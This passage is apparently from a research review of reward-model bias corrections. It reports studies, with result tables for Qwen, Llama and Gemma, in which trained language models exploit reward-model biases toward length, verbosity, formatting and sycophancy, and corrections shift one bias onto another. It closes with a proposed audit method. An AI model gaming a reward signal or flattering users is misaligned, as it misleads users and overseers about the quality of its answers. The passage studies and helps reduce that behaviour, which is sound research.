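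Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated from a fixed set of audit responses can establish whether a correction will work, even if the researcher knows the true quality of every response. Their proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the audit data the same and changes only the language model that training starts from. Depending on the starting model, quality either improves or falls, with or without a shift in another unwanted attribute. The result also applies to conjoint estimates if the profiles don't come from the model that the developer will train. They also prove that measuring quality and every listed attribute in the models trained with and without the correction is enough to tell these outcomes apart, which is nearly true by definition because those measurements define the outcomes.

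Published corrections have the same problem. One method fits a smooth curve to the relationship between length and reward, then subtracts it from the reward. Across five reward models on the benchmark AlpacaEval, it reduced the average absolute correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But those correlations pool responses to different prompts, while best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer reward models ended up with negative correlations, three of which were stronger than before the correction. On grade-school mathematics, all five models had positive correlations after the correction, and one model's best-of-N accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points.

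Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it to another attribute. For five of them, quality fell in at least one setting. For twelve, the papers reported better quality after selection or training but did not report the other attributes that would show whether the bias had shifted. For the remaining thirteen, the papers did not measure quality after optimization.

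### Two methods that correct several attributes

Correcting several attributes together might avoid this. BiasReducer, Liu and colleagues' method for editing a reward model's final layer, covers length, unnecessary verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) targets five surface features: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. Its method finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with each feature and fixes them at their median values whenever the reward model scores a response. This changes fewer than 2% of the neurons.

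Liu and colleagues used one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, to train two language models with GRPO, with and without their corrections. Claude Sonnet 5 judged responses to 100 new prompts.

| Language model | Reward used in training | Quality, 1–10 | Unnecessarily verbose | Sycophantic | Mean words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
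| | Corrected | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| | Corrected | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

The corrected reward produced shorter and less verbose responses without lowering judged quality. The differences in sycophancy are less certain because they amount to four and eight responses out of 100. The judge also checked for unsupported confidence, but Liu and colleagues do not report that result. The omission is unfortunate because confidence rose when Lamparth and colleagues penalized length.

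Applying more corrections doesn't always raise accuracy more. For the reward model InternLM2-7B, on human votes where style and preference conflict, one correction raised accuracy by 16.3 percentage points, two by 7.1, three by 13.8 and four by 18.9. The same correction can help one reward model and harm another. Reducing dependence on sycophancy raised the accuracy of one eight-billion-parameter model on all three bias benchmarks, by 3 to 12 points, but lowered RM-Mistral-7B's on all three by about one point. BiasReducer therefore chooses corrections separately for each dataset. It also limits their strength so that accuracy on ordinary preference pairs falls by no more than two points. That limit protects overall accuracy but doesn't identify which kinds of response the model judges less accurately.

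Shinoda and colleagues tested their method with direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse responses. To make the training pairs, a reward model chose the best and worst of five responses to each of 60,000 prompts. The table shows the effect on Gemma-2-9b-it when the reward model was GRM, which has two billion parameters. The two length corrections are a fixed penalty per character and the curve-fitting method that Lamparth and colleagues tested.

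| Reward used to choose the pairs | Change in length from before training | Exclamation marks per response | Bold markers per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 0.42 | 14.8 |
| Original | +16% | 0.50 | 21.2 |
| Fixed length penalty | −10% | 0.66 | 18.3 |
| Fitted length curve | +9% | 0.62 | 20.0 |
| Neurons fixed at medians | +14% | 0.49 | 20.1 |

Both length corrections increased the use of exclamation marks, which looks like another case of substitution. But the increase was small and did not occur with a second reward model, FsfairX. Correcting length also reduced the use of bold text, so changing one attribute can improve another.

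Fixing the neurons avoided the rise in exclamation marks but left most of the added length and bold text. With FsfairX, it hardly changed which responses the reward model chose, perhaps because the tuning procedure selected far fewer neurons. A correction that changes little will usually have few side effects. The results include some small losses, although Shinoda and colleagues describe their method as free of trade-offs. Both reward models became about one percentage point less accurate on pairs where the better response had fewer paragraphs. When GRM chose the training pairs for Gemma, the intervention lowered the trained model's MT-Bench score from 8.01 to 7.89. It improved results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, in three of four comparisons, by at most one point.

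BiasReducer covers more of the attributes in a conjoint study of length, hedging, flattery and correctness, and it changed the trained models' behavior more. Shinoda and colleagues describe more fully what happened to the other surface features after training. Neither study separates flattery from agreement with the user or reports how training changed the models' hedging.

### What an audit needs for a forecast

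An audit meant to forecast training has to start with the language model that the developer will train. The researcher could sample 256 responses to each of a few hundred training prompts, score them with the reward model, and label their attributes, including correctness. These samples show which combinations of attributes the language model produces and how the attributes are correlated. They also show how often each attribute would appear in best-of-N selection for any N up to 256, without further sampling. The researcher should break down the results by prompt, or at least by whether the user is right and whether the language model can answer the question.

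The same scores give estimates of M₁ and M₀ for any chosen β. If a handful of responses account for most of either average, there are too few samples to forecast the result of training at that β. The researcher also needs to know the scale of the rewards relative to β. A correction can change that scale without changing which response scores higher, so the change would not show up in ranking accuracy.

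Factorial experiments can test combinations of attributes that are too rare to appear in samples from the model being trained. Suppose that model seldom gives a confident wrong answer with a compliment, but the reward model scores such answers very highly when a researcher writes them. Someone who looked only at ordinary samples would have little warning that training might make these answers common.

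A short training run can then test the forecast. Lamparth and colleagues recommend starting from at least two models of different origins and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. A developer who plans to correct the reward should repeat the run with the corrected version. The measurements can rule out substitution only among the attributes measured, so someone should also read the trained model's responses for unexpected changes. No published study seems to have made such a forecast from a factorial experiment on a reward model and then checked it by training.
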